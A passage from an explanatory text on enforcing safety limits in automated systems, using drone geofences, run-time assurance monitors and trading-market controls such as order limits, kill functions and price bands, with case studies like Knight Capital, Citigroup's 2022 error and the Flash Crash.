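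A rule that forbids changes to a policy's parameters would not prevent this. Designers can clear the memory before each mission, which limits adaptation to what a drone can learn in a single flight. They can also test the policy over long sequences of flights to see how it behaves once its memory is full. Neither measure is enough if the drones store information elsewhere. A swarm that marks routes with virtual pheromones can adapt as a group even if each drone's memory is cleared between flights, because the marks remain. A freeze therefore has to specify which memories, maps and messages can change, as well as which parameters.

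Freezing a policy also gives up some of the adaptability that led engineers to choose a learning system. A drone's rotors wear down, buildings go up along its route and the weather changes with the seasons. A policy trained in summer may brake too late on its first icy morning and, if frozen, will repeat the mistake the next day. The maker can collect data from the whole fleet, retrain the policy and release a new version after testing, but until then the fleet has to fly with the known fault or stay on the ground. Installing the new version on every drone at once would give any new error to all of them, so a cautious maker would start with a few.

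A filter outside the policy can preserve some adaptation during use, because the policy can keep learning while the filter stays fixed. This works only for limits that designers can express as a check on each action. A limit that exists only in the policy's parameters must be retested after each further round of learning. For weapons, some proposed rules directly restrict learning during use.

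## Drones: geofences and who can switch them off

A geofence is a filter that enforces one limit, the boundary of an area that a drone must not leave or enter. Many consumer drone pilots have encountered one, because drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI blocked flight in no-fly zones for years before the company replaced the blocks with warnings.

### From a position to a stop

Several times per second, a geofence estimates the drone's position and velocity, usually from satellite navigation, and predicts the path the drone would take if it began its fallback action now. If that path comes too close to a stored boundary, such as a polygon on a map with a maximum height, the geofence triggers the fallback.

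The filter in the hospital example allowed for the delay and the braking. A geofence also has to allow for errors in the estimated position, so a drone that brakes and hovers must begin its fallback at a distance from the boundary of at least

vt + v²/2a + e

where v is the speed towards the boundary, t the delay before braking starts, a the braking and e the largest error in the estimated position. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared, reacts after half a second and may be 5 metres from where it appears to be. It travels 10 metres during the delay and 50 metres while braking, so with the 5-metre margin it must begin at 65 metres. At half the speed, the distance falls to 5 + 12.5 + 5 = 22.5 metres.

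Because of these distances, in a square field 300 metres wide, this drone may fly straight at the nearest edge at full speed only inside a central square 170 metres wide, about a third of the field's area. In a field 100 metres wide, it can never do so.

The hardest number to choose is e, because nobody knows the largest possible error beforehand. A maker might pick a margin that covers 95 percent of position readings. With 500 drones in the air, about 25 would then have errors larger than the margin at any moment. Drones that fly close together also share some of their error, because they receive signals from the same satellites through the same air. A whole group can therefore appear to be a few metres east of where it is.

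The distance a drone needs to stay inside the boundary depends on its fallback. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so it has to turn away. At 20 metres per second and a bank angle of 45 degrees, its turning circle has a radius of about 41 metres. A drone that cuts its motors at the same speed, 50 metres up, falls for 3.2 seconds and, without air resistance, travels another 64 metres forward. With the same delay and position error, the motors must therefore cut out 79 metres from the boundary, farther away than braking would have to start. From a height of 100 metres, the distance is about 105 metres. Cutting power is also acceptable only if nobody is underneath.

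Some fallbacks need the same information whose loss triggers them. FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart* describes a show in which the operator had programmed 200 drones to return to their launch point if they lost the signal. Several lost satellite navigation and went into emergency landing instead, because a drone cannot fly back to a set point without knowing its own position. The operator's chief executive said the drones still had radio contact but "just didn't know where they were without GPS". The operator recovered 145 drones and let 55 come down in a lake.

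### A fence outside the autopilot

The easiest place to put a geofence is in the autopilot, which already has the position estimate and controls the motors. Stevens and Atkins (2016) point out that such a fence relies on the same hardware and software as everything else, so a fault that sends the drone off course may also disable the fence. They designed a separate geofence with its own guidance modes for keeping a drone inside a test range and tried it in simulation.

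Suppose the autopilot steers the drone toward the boundary by mistake on one flight in 1,000, and the geofence fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the drone crosses the boundary on one flight in a million. But if both use the same satellite receiver, and a fault in it causes both failures on one flight in 10,000, the drone crosses at least a hundred times as often. Making the rest of the geofence more reliable would hardly reduce that rate.

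The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is a general design for this problem. A complex controller, such as a learned policy, normally flies the drone. A simple controller, such as "brake and hover", is the backup, and a monitor switches between them. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the drone inside the boundary. At each step, the monitor checks whether the complex controller could take the drone out of R before the next check. If it could, the monitor switches to the simple controller.

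R resembles the winning region of a shield but is usually smaller, because it includes only the states from which one particular controller can keep the rule. A skilled pilot might save a drone by swerving where "brake and hover" would fail, so a monitor that relies on "brake and hover" has to intervene earlier. But engineers need to analyse only that controller, which they understand completely.

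The collision filters on mobile robots change a command as little as possible, but a Simplex monitor replaces the controller, so its designers also have to decide when to hand control back. If the policy regains control as soon as the drone is back in R, it may steer the drone straight for the boundary again, and the drone will stop and start there until its battery runs low.

ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, applies the same idea, generally called run-time assurance, to aircraft in its practice F3269. The practice describes an aircraft with a complex function that its developer cannot fully verify, a safety monitor, and one or more recovery functions. The developer checks the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions most strictly, since they have to work even if the complex function does something unexpected.

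Goodloe, Scott and Perez (2024), in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, explain why small parts are easier to trust. A formal proof covers every possible run of a program, while a test covers only the cases someone tried. Most software is too large to prove correct, and the work needs specialists, but a monitor that only compares a position with a boundary is small enough to prove correct.

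### How NASA tested Safeguard

Safeguard is a geofencing unit that NASA developed for small and midsize drones. It is a separate device that works independently of the autopilot. Before a flight, the operator loads the areas the drone must stay in, the areas it must avoid and its altitude limits. NASA's Hayhurst describes the design as a version of Simplex that does not rely solely on GPS, so a false satellite signal that would defeat an ordinary geofence will not necessarily defeat Safeguard.

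NASA's engineers formally verified the algorithms that detect the boundary, including boundaries with complicated shapes. One common method checks whether a point lies inside a polygon by drawing a straight line from the point in any direction and counting the edges it crosses. An odd number means that the point is inside. But if the line passes through a corner, a carelessly written program may count two crossings instead of one and report that a drone inside the area is outside it. Random tests would almost never find this error, but a proof has to cover lines that pass through corners.

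The engineers also verified and validated the software to the Class B level of the standards NASA uses for spacecraft. They connected the real hardware to a simulator, ran many simulated flights with random variations, flew the unit on several kinds of aircraft, and tested it with NASA's traffic management service for drones.

In a later series of flights, multirotor drones carried Safeguard, sometimes only as a payload and sometimes with the ability to end the flight. For the flights it could end, the team built a simple companion device that terminated the flight when Safeguard sent its signal. They also let two drones fall, measured their paths, and used the results to predict where a drone would land. These measurements matter because air resistance and wind can considerably change the 64 metres in the falling-drone example above.

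More recent work has gone beyond fixed boundaries. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of small drones whose safety functions ran independently of an unassured autopilot. The system estimated risk during the flight and could carry out a contingency action itself or leave it to the pilot. Risk estimates can help a drone choose a better place to come down, but they also give engineers more to verify than a fixed boundary does.

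Verification cannot ensure that the boundary loaded into a geofencing unit is correct. Hayhurst lists data quality among the main challenges for geofencing, along with navigation, reliable components, software and complicated surroundings. Each unit also constrains only its own drone, so it cannot enforce a limit on a collective property such as crowding.

### European duties to warn, prevent and terminate

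Regulation (EU) 2019/945 sorts drones in the European Union into classes and sets product requirements that differ greatly from class to class.

Drones in classes C1 to C3, which include many consumer and light professional models, must have a "geo-awareness" system. The pilot can load current data on restricted zones into the system, and it must warn the pilot about a possible breach and when the position estimate is too poor for it to work properly. The regulation does not require the drone to stop at the boundary. If the maker adds a function that does stop it, the function must not make the flight unsafe and must clearly inform the pilot when it intervenes.

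The rules are stricter for class C6, which is meant for certain flights beyond the pilot's sight, over controlled ground in sparsely populated areas. A C6 drone must have a means of staying within horizontal and vertical limits that the operator programs. The pilot must also be able to terminate the flight by forcing the drone down and stopping its powered horizontal movement. The means of termination must be independent of the autopilot and of the function that keeps the drone within its limits. Class C5, for flights within the pilot's sight over controlled ground in populated areas, also requires an independent means of termination but no automatic containment.

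The required warning is therefore a soft constraint, while the required containment is a hard one. Termination is control in use, because the pilot has to notice the problem and act over a working radio link. With a swarm, the pilot also has to decide which drones to bring down, and may have nowhere safe to drop them all.

Even for C6 drones, the law requires a limit but doesn't specify it. The operator programs the permitted volume and can change it before every flight. This is sensible, because quarry and railway surveys need different volumes, but it means the guarantee depends on the operator entering the right numbers.

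### American rules for flights beyond sight

In the United States, operators currently rely on various waivers and exemptions to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, according to NBAA's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. Congress gave it 16 months from then, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final rule was still under White House review, which had begun on 10 July.

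The proposal would reduce people's role in each flight. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the industry relies on "technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight", so the agency would not require pilot certificates. According to Pilot Institute, a "flight coordinator" would monitor the drones, perhaps several at once, through a simplified interface with limited ability to intervene. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the aircraft. According to an FAA fact sheet, manufacturers would develop and test their drones to meet consensus standards (technical standards agreed within the industry). Smaller, lower-risk operations would need a permit, and higher-risk ones a certificate.

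Ryan explains that Part 108 would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones in some circumstances. There are exceptions near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busy airports, and over the most densely populated areas. The rule makes the drone's task easier, because it can rely on radio signals to find the aircraft it has to avoid. But the pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter would have to see and avoid a drone that may be less than a metre across.

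This resembles the shields that rely on a neighbour's promise, but here the neighbour is a person who may not be able to keep it. The FAA seems to have found the question difficult. In January 2026 it reopened the public comment period for *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, asking specifically about electronic broadcasting and right of way. Ryan adds that a later Government Accountability Office report found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

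### How DJI turned its no-fly zones into warnings

DJI's geofence used to stop drones from entering restricted zones. According to Fortune (2015), the system compared the drone's GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user and blocked entry. At the time, DJI was preparing to add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events, and to make the new version a "mandatory" update in the United States and Europe. EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes "Geo-Fencing" From DJI Drones In The U.S* traces the geofence to a 2015 accident in which a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn.

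On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped blocking most of its consumer and professional drones in the United States from flying in no-fly zones. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would show FAA data instead of the company's own maps, and that former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* reported that pilots now receive a warning and decide for themselves whether to fly on. The zones include airports, power plants and the White House.

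DJI justified the update by saying that it had made similar changes in the European Union in 2024 and that the update was in line with the aims of Remote ID, the FAA requirement that drones broadcast their identity and position. The change is defensible, because using the regulator's data should make the zones on the screen match the law more closely, and because a block can stop people who have permission to fly, such as a fire service that wants to look at a fire from above. But Remote ID helps the authorities find the pilot of a drone that is already in a forbidden zone, whereas a geofence is meant to keep the drone out.

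Critics objected to both the change and its timing. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* expressed surprise that DJI had made illegal flights easier so soon after a small DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft collided over the Los Angeles wildfires. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) cited the same collision as a reason to doubt that all pilots would follow the rules. The collision supports the general worry about careless pilots, but it offers little evidence about the update, because it happened under the old system, whose blocking geofence did not prevent it. Judging the update's effect would require comparing how many drones entered restricted zones before and after it, adjusted for how many were flying.

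DJI removed the limit itself; no drone had learned a way around the geofence. Keeping the boundary file out of reach of a learning algorithm would have made no difference, because DJI could add the block with one software update and remove it with another. In a swarm, such an update would lift the limit on every drone at once. In Europe, the maker of a C1 drone can make this change because the law requires only the warning, but the maker of a C6 drone cannot remove containment and still meet the requirements of that class.

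US regulators have since turned to other measures. In May 2026, the FAA proposed letting operators of certain fixed sites apply for legal restrictions on nearby drone flights (Federal Register, 2026). These restrictions would give pilots clearer rules but would not physically stop a drone. According to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026), the Federal Communications Commission tightened its procedures for modifying devices, including drones, from 13 October 2026 on national security grounds. It has also proposed to ban the import and marketing of foreign "military-grade" drones, a category that includes swarming drones. The commission's measures affect which drones Americans can buy more than where the drones can fly.

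### One wrong centre point for 500 drones

An operator can put a geofence in the wrong place even when the maker has left it switched on. On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements launched a holiday show with 500 drones at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Drones collided in the first seconds and fell, and one struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery.

These drones followed a script and did not learn. A file contained the final flight path for each one, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The accident therefore provides no evidence about learning, but a swarm of learning drones could have received its boundary from the same laptop.

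WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports the National Transportation Safety Board's final findings on a drone show collision. The show's centre in the software was about 5 metres from the intended place, so the system assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. When someone adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones, which left two with different positions. Several drones crossed paths during takeoff and collided. The board found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the launch site.

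The pilot had also entered the heading about 7 degrees wrong, which brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The effect of a heading error grows with distance from the centre of rotation. An error of 7 degrees moves a point 50 metres from the centre by about 6 metres, and a point 150 metres away by about 18.

The geofence turned with the show and ended up too close to the audience. Its buffer was also too large. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. The larger buffer reduced the safety area, presumably because it let drones stray farther from the planned show before the fence took effect.

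Even a perfect geofence would have held the drones to the wrong boundary. Comparing the drones with one another would not have revealed the problem, because the same error affected the whole group. A faulty motor or battery, by contrast, usually makes a single drone stand out.

The geofence was not perfect, however. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone that hit the boy climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly and then descended, reaching about 30 metres per second before it crossed the geofence. It was still moving at about 20 metres per second when it hit him. A drone braking at 4 metres per second squared would need more than 110 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, and this one may not have been able to brake at all after a collision. The distance between the show and the crowd was the only protection left against an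 out-of-control drone, and the wrong boundary reduced it.

The board found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the show's settings. Software could do part of this check by comparing the plan with the positions the drones report while they stand in their grid before launch. Single readings may be off by a few metres in different directions, but averaging over 500 drones should reveal a 5-metre offset from the plan, unless the drones share a satellite error of about the same size. A wrong heading would make the grid appear rotated.

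When the drones began to fall, the pilot let the show continue. He told investigators that pausing it took several steps and that bringing back hundreds of drones in mid-air could create new dangers. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further incident, which is consistent with his judgement but does not prove it right. Stopping is a simple fallback for one drone, but when hundreds fly on crossing paths, the designers have to work out beforehand how the group can stop safely from any point in the show.

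Sky Elements agreed with the findings and told FOX 35 Orlando that it now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent checks of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. Locking the settings prevents a tired pilot from changing them at the lakeside, but it would not have corrected the buffer on the laptop, which was wrong because nobody had changed it.

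## Trading algorithms: order limits and market halts

The programs that trade on a stock exchange belong to many competing firms, unlike the drones in a show, which all belong to one operator. The programs react to each other within milliseconds, and no firm knows the rules that another firm's program follows. Some programs change only when a person rewrites them, while others adapt to recent prices. Regulators and exchanges therefore rely on limits that apply to every order, whatever program sent it.

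### Four layers of limits

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a number of shares, often with a worst acceptable price. Limits apply to orders at four levels.

| Layer | What it limits | Who controls it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | Size, price and total value of orders | The broker | The broker's system refuses the order |
| Kill function | All of a firm's open orders | The firm | The firm cancels them |
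| Price band | The price of one share | The exchanges | Trading in that share pauses |
| Market-wide halt | The fall of the whole market | The exchanges | All share trading stops |

In the United States, the price band for a large company's share normally extends 5 percent either side of its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Market-wide halts depend on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. If the index falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent. Neither of these halts applies late in the day. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

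Pre-trade checks and kill functions limit what one firm does, while price bands and market-wide halts limit the market price, a collective property that results from everyone's orders.

Refusing an order keeps it from moving the price, but this fallback action is less safe when the order is half of a pair, because the other half may still trade. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), in which the British bank regulator fined Citigroup's London trading firm, describes such a case from May 2018. A client was moving 3,516,027 shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange refused both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff noticed the refused purchase, split it in two and got 2,000,000 shares of it into the closing auction. They did not notice the refused sale until the auction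 was over. The one-sided purchase pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

### Direct and exclusive control

Most investors reach an exchange through a broker, which is legally responsible for every order sent under its identifier. By 2010, some brokers let customers' programs send orders under that identifier straight to the exchange without any checks, which traders called "naked" access. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders per second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

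Each of those orders is worth only $6,000, so a $1 million limit per order would let them all through. A $10 million limit on their total value would stop the program in less than two seconds. The rule therefore requires both kinds of check before an order reaches the market. The broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that appear erroneous and orders that would put a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold.

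These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund's program therefore cannot raise its own limit, however much it has learned, because the limit is in a system that the fund does not own. The separation is weaker when a broker trades with its own money, because the same firm owns both the program and the limit. The rule allows only authorised persons to access trading systems, but the firm decides whom to authorise.

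JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception to the rule. A broker may pass specific regulatory checks to a customer that is also a broker, provided that the customer is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. Brokers may also use another company's software if they keep exclusive control of it and examine how it works. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists cases in which firms lost that control by letting a trading venue set their financial thresholds.

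The SEC requires limits but lets each broker choose the thresholds, just as the European rules for C6 drones leave the choice of limit to the operator. The broker reviews its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies that they comply.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have price collars, which block orders too far from the market price, and limits on the size and number of its orders. The firm also needs a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person switches it back on, and a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every venue. The firm may send an order that its checks have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances, after risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it, so neither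 the program nor the trader can override the checks alone.

Firms must also test a program before they first use it and before any substantial update. This suits programs that people rewrite from time to time, but a program that adjusts itself slightly after every trade may change completely within a year without any single update being substantial.

### Knight Capital: a limit connected to nothing

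On 1 August 2012, about a year after Rule 15c3-5 came into force, Knight Capital, a broker that handled around a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events.

Knight's router split each customer order, the "parent", into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It ran on eight servers. A technician installed new software on seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, programmers had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a parent order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened, the eighth server therefore began sending child orders and did not stop when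 the parent orders were complete.

A simple check at the router's exit would have caught this. Let Q be the number of shares in the parent order, E the number already traded and L the number in child orders still waiting at an exchange. The router may send a new child order of q shares only if

q ≤ Q − E − L

If a customer wants 1,000 shares, Knight has bought 600 and orders for 300 are waiting, the next child order can be for at most 100. If the check left out the waiting orders, it would allow 400, and Knight might end up with 1,300. The remaining allowance, which is the customer's order minus the shares bought and the shares in waiting orders, works like a barrier function, since the router is safe as long as the allowance never falls below zero. The SEC found that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, and that its position limits did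 not count outstanding orders.

Knight's systems checked orders before they reached the router. The 212 small customer orders passed these checks because they were ordinary, and the router then turned them into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The checks could not catch this error because they came before the router, and a check has to come after every component that can change the action.

Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unexplained shares, but no software blocked orders when the account exceeded it. Staff had to watch a screen that showed the positions but not the limits, and the screen lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy and owed $3.15 billion of stocks it had not meant to sell. If these positions grew at a steady pace, they passed the limit within the first second.

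Staff could also have prevented the accident. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. During the search they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. A kill function would have let them stop the trading without first finding the cause, though it would not have got rid of the shares that Knight already held.

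Before the accident, Knight had assessed its own compliance and concluded that its controls satisfied the rule. The first case brought under the rule ended in a $12 million penalty for Knight (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was almost forty times as large, so Knight already had a strong financial reason to install a working limit. However, it seems that no reviewer asked what would happen if the router itself failed.

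### Citigroup: hard blocks on the parts but not the whole

On 2 May 2022, hard blocks at Citigroup's London firm stopped more than half of a mistaken order. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) defines hard blocks as limits that individual traders cannot override, unlike soft blocks, which they can dismiss.

A trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. At over $7,600 per unit, this created a basket worth $444 billion. The field the trader used as a check should have shown that total, but the price data were missing and the software used a price of −1 instead. The field therefore read −58,000,000, which looked like the intended $58 million.

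| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Left after hard blocks on single orders | 291 | $196bn |
| Left after refusals for missing data and closed markets | 284 | $189bn |
| Still free to trade after suspensions during execution | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The hard blocks refused any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares but did not limit the basket as a whole. A basket of 349 orders, each just under $2 billion, could have reached almost $700 billion without breaking the value limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, but the firm had never introduced it in London. The New York limit was $4 billion by the time of the accident, and the FCA concludes that it would have cancelled every order.

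The soft blocks did not stop the rest of the basket. A single pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which the Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 as hard blocks. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and one click overrode all the soft warnings. The most relevant warning, about the size of the basket, gave no figure because market data was missing. The missing data had also weakened the trader's own check. A second window then showed the correct remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

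An algorithm began selling the shares in small slices over the day, so only $1.4 billion reached the market in 14 minutes. During that time, other controls suspended most of the orders. One of them suspended trading in a share if its price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident. At 15 percent, it suspended eight orders. Under FINRA's guidance, American brokers should make sure that temporary changes revert to the old value, which would have returned the threshold to 5 percent.

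Staff were supposed to catch what the software missed, but the team that monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As European share indices fell, that desk searched the news for the cause. A second team's software filtered out almost all the relevant alerts, and the team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the orders. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4 percent within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid the two regulators about £62 million in fines.

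Citigroup then added the $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the limit for single orders to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5 percent. The new basket limit is still about 70 times the size of the intended trade. A hard limit has to allow the largest legitimate order, so it catches gross errors but lets many smaller ones through. The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately. A test that followed a mistaken order through all of them might have revealed the missing limit.

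### The Flash Crash: every order within its limit

Knight and Citigroup each sent orders they did not want. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent in minutes and recovered soon afterwards. The official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), centres on a seller that, unlike Knight and Citigroup, placed its order deliberately. Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, wrote the report.

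According to the report's summary, reprinted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. The company used an algorithm that aimed to make up 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had used people and algorithms that took price and time into account, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

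A target of 9 percent seems cautious, because it ties the seller to what the market can absorb. The weakness is that the seller's own contracts add to the volume. Suppose that other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract that the algorithm sells changes hands m times within the minute. If S is what the algorithm sells in one minute, it sells

0.09 × (10,000 + mS)

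in the next. If each buyer keeps the contract, m is 1 and sales settle at about 990 a minute. If fast traders pass each contract on until it has changed hands six times, sales settle at almost twice that. Above about eleven times, they never settle and grow every minute. The algorithm obeys its 9 percent rule throughout, but other agents' behaviour determines how many contracts the rule permits.

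FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that by 2:45 on the day of the flash crash, long-term sellers had sold about 80,000 contracts net and long-term buyers had bought about 50,000, so other traders had to absorb the difference. A mutual fund company accounted for about 35,000 of the contracts sold. *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) quotes a lesson from the official report, that the interaction of trading programs "can quickly erode liquidity", the supply of orders from people willing to trade near the current price.

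Limits on each firm's orders would not have prevented this. If 1,000 firms are each allowed to sell $10 million of shares a minute, together they can sell $10 billion, and they are most likely to do so when all their programs respond to the same fall in price. No broker can check the total, because each sees only its own customers' orders. Limits on single orders also cannot stop pricing programs from learning to keep prices high, since each price may look normal.

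The official report on the flash crash found no market manipulation, according to a New York Times article quoted in *What Caused Flash Crash* (Drum, 2010). US authorities later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the fall, and he pleaded guilty to related offences in 2016. How much his orders mattered remains disputed, but in either case the fall depended on how other programs responded.

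### Five seconds without trading

The fall in the E-Mini ended at 2:45:28 p.m., when a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that the safeguard is meant to prevent an avalanche of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. If those orders would drive the price outside a permitted range, the exchange stops executing trades. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, so new buyers can arrive before trading resumes.

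According to the passage of the report that Drum quotes, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. FOW adds that the mutual fund company's algorithm kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,700 a minute. If it completed its order by 2:51, it sold the other 40,000 at more than twice that rate. The recovery therefore did not depend on stopping the seller. The pause seems more likely to have helped by giving other programs time to place buy orders.

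Arguments for halts often rely on this five-second pause, but it is a single event. It came at the lowest price of the day, which might have attracted buyers anyway. The pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares had their own liquidity crisis from about 2:45.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in a share when its price moved too fast, but its competitors did not. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that this difference made the fall in those shares worse. A slowdown gives buyers time to arrive if a share trades on only one exchange. If it also trades elsewhere, impatient sellers can go to an exchange with fewer buyers and push the price down there.

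This was a reason to halt trading on all exchanges at once. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a share on all US exchanges for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Price bands later replaced this rule. A simple halt comes after a trade at an extreme price, whereas a band blocks that trade.

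### August 2015: 1,278 halts in one day

The bands faced their first severe test on 24 August 2015, after a fall in Asian share prices. They triggered 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves.

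Normally, the price of such a fund stays close to the value of what it holds. If the fund becomes cheaper than its shares, professional traders buy the fund and sell the shares until the gap closes. To do this, they must know what the shares are worth and be able to trade them, and that morning they often could do neither. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the E-Mini had already fallen to its own 5 percent limit before the stock market opened at 9:30, so traders could not tell from its price how much further the market might fall. InvestmentNews reports that safeguards against a disorderly start kept nearly half of the shares that the funds held from trading on the NYSE at the opening.

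Suppose a fund was worth $100 the day before and holds equal amounts of 100 stocks. Of these, 52 are trading and have fallen by 5 percent, while 48 have not opened. If those 48 are unchanged, the fund is worth $97.40. If they have fallen by 15 percent, it is worth $90.20. A cautious trader will bid no more than $90.20, and many will not bid at all. Anyone who has to sell the fund at once may push its price far below either figure. Global X, a company that sells such funds, says some traded more than 40 percent away from the value of their holdings.

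The bands then slowed the recovery. Suppose the fund fell to $70 before trading paused, but its true value is $95. If it reopens at $70 with a band of 10 percent, it may rise only to $77 before the next pause. If the band moves up with the price after each pause, trading pauses again at about $85 and $93. The fund goes through three pauses, or 15 minutes, before it returns to a sensible price. This seems to have happened often. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), in *US Equity Market Structure*, count 773 halts at the upper edge of a band and 505 at the lower edge. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, finds that about 60 percent of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows.

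Each limit worked as intended. The futures limit stopped a steep fall, the opening safeguards prevented trades at unreliable prices, and the bands paused trading in funds whose prices moved too fast. But the first two also removed information that traders needed to price the funds, which made the funds more likely to hit the bands. Two drones can get stuck in a similar way when each hovers to avoid the other, but in this case prices elsewhere kept moving while trading in the funds was stopped.

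The halts were probably not the only cause. Novick and colleagues work for BlackRock, a large fund manager that has a reason to blame market rules instead of funds. InvestmentNews notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although all shares listed on Nasdaq opened on time, and that 80 percent of exchange-traded products were never halted. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* finds that the pauses in funds came from a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of buyers and sellers. Funds that closely followed the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, perhaps because investors used them to sell the whole market quickly. Heavy selling may therefore have started the trouble, and the halts may have made it harder to correct.

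The exchanges responded by coordinating their limits. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that differences in when and how exchanges acted had made the problems worse. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* proposes allowing a wider range of prices in the auctions that restart trading, and waiting for new price bands before resuming. In the example above, a wider auction could let the fund reopen at $95 instead of climbing there in steps.

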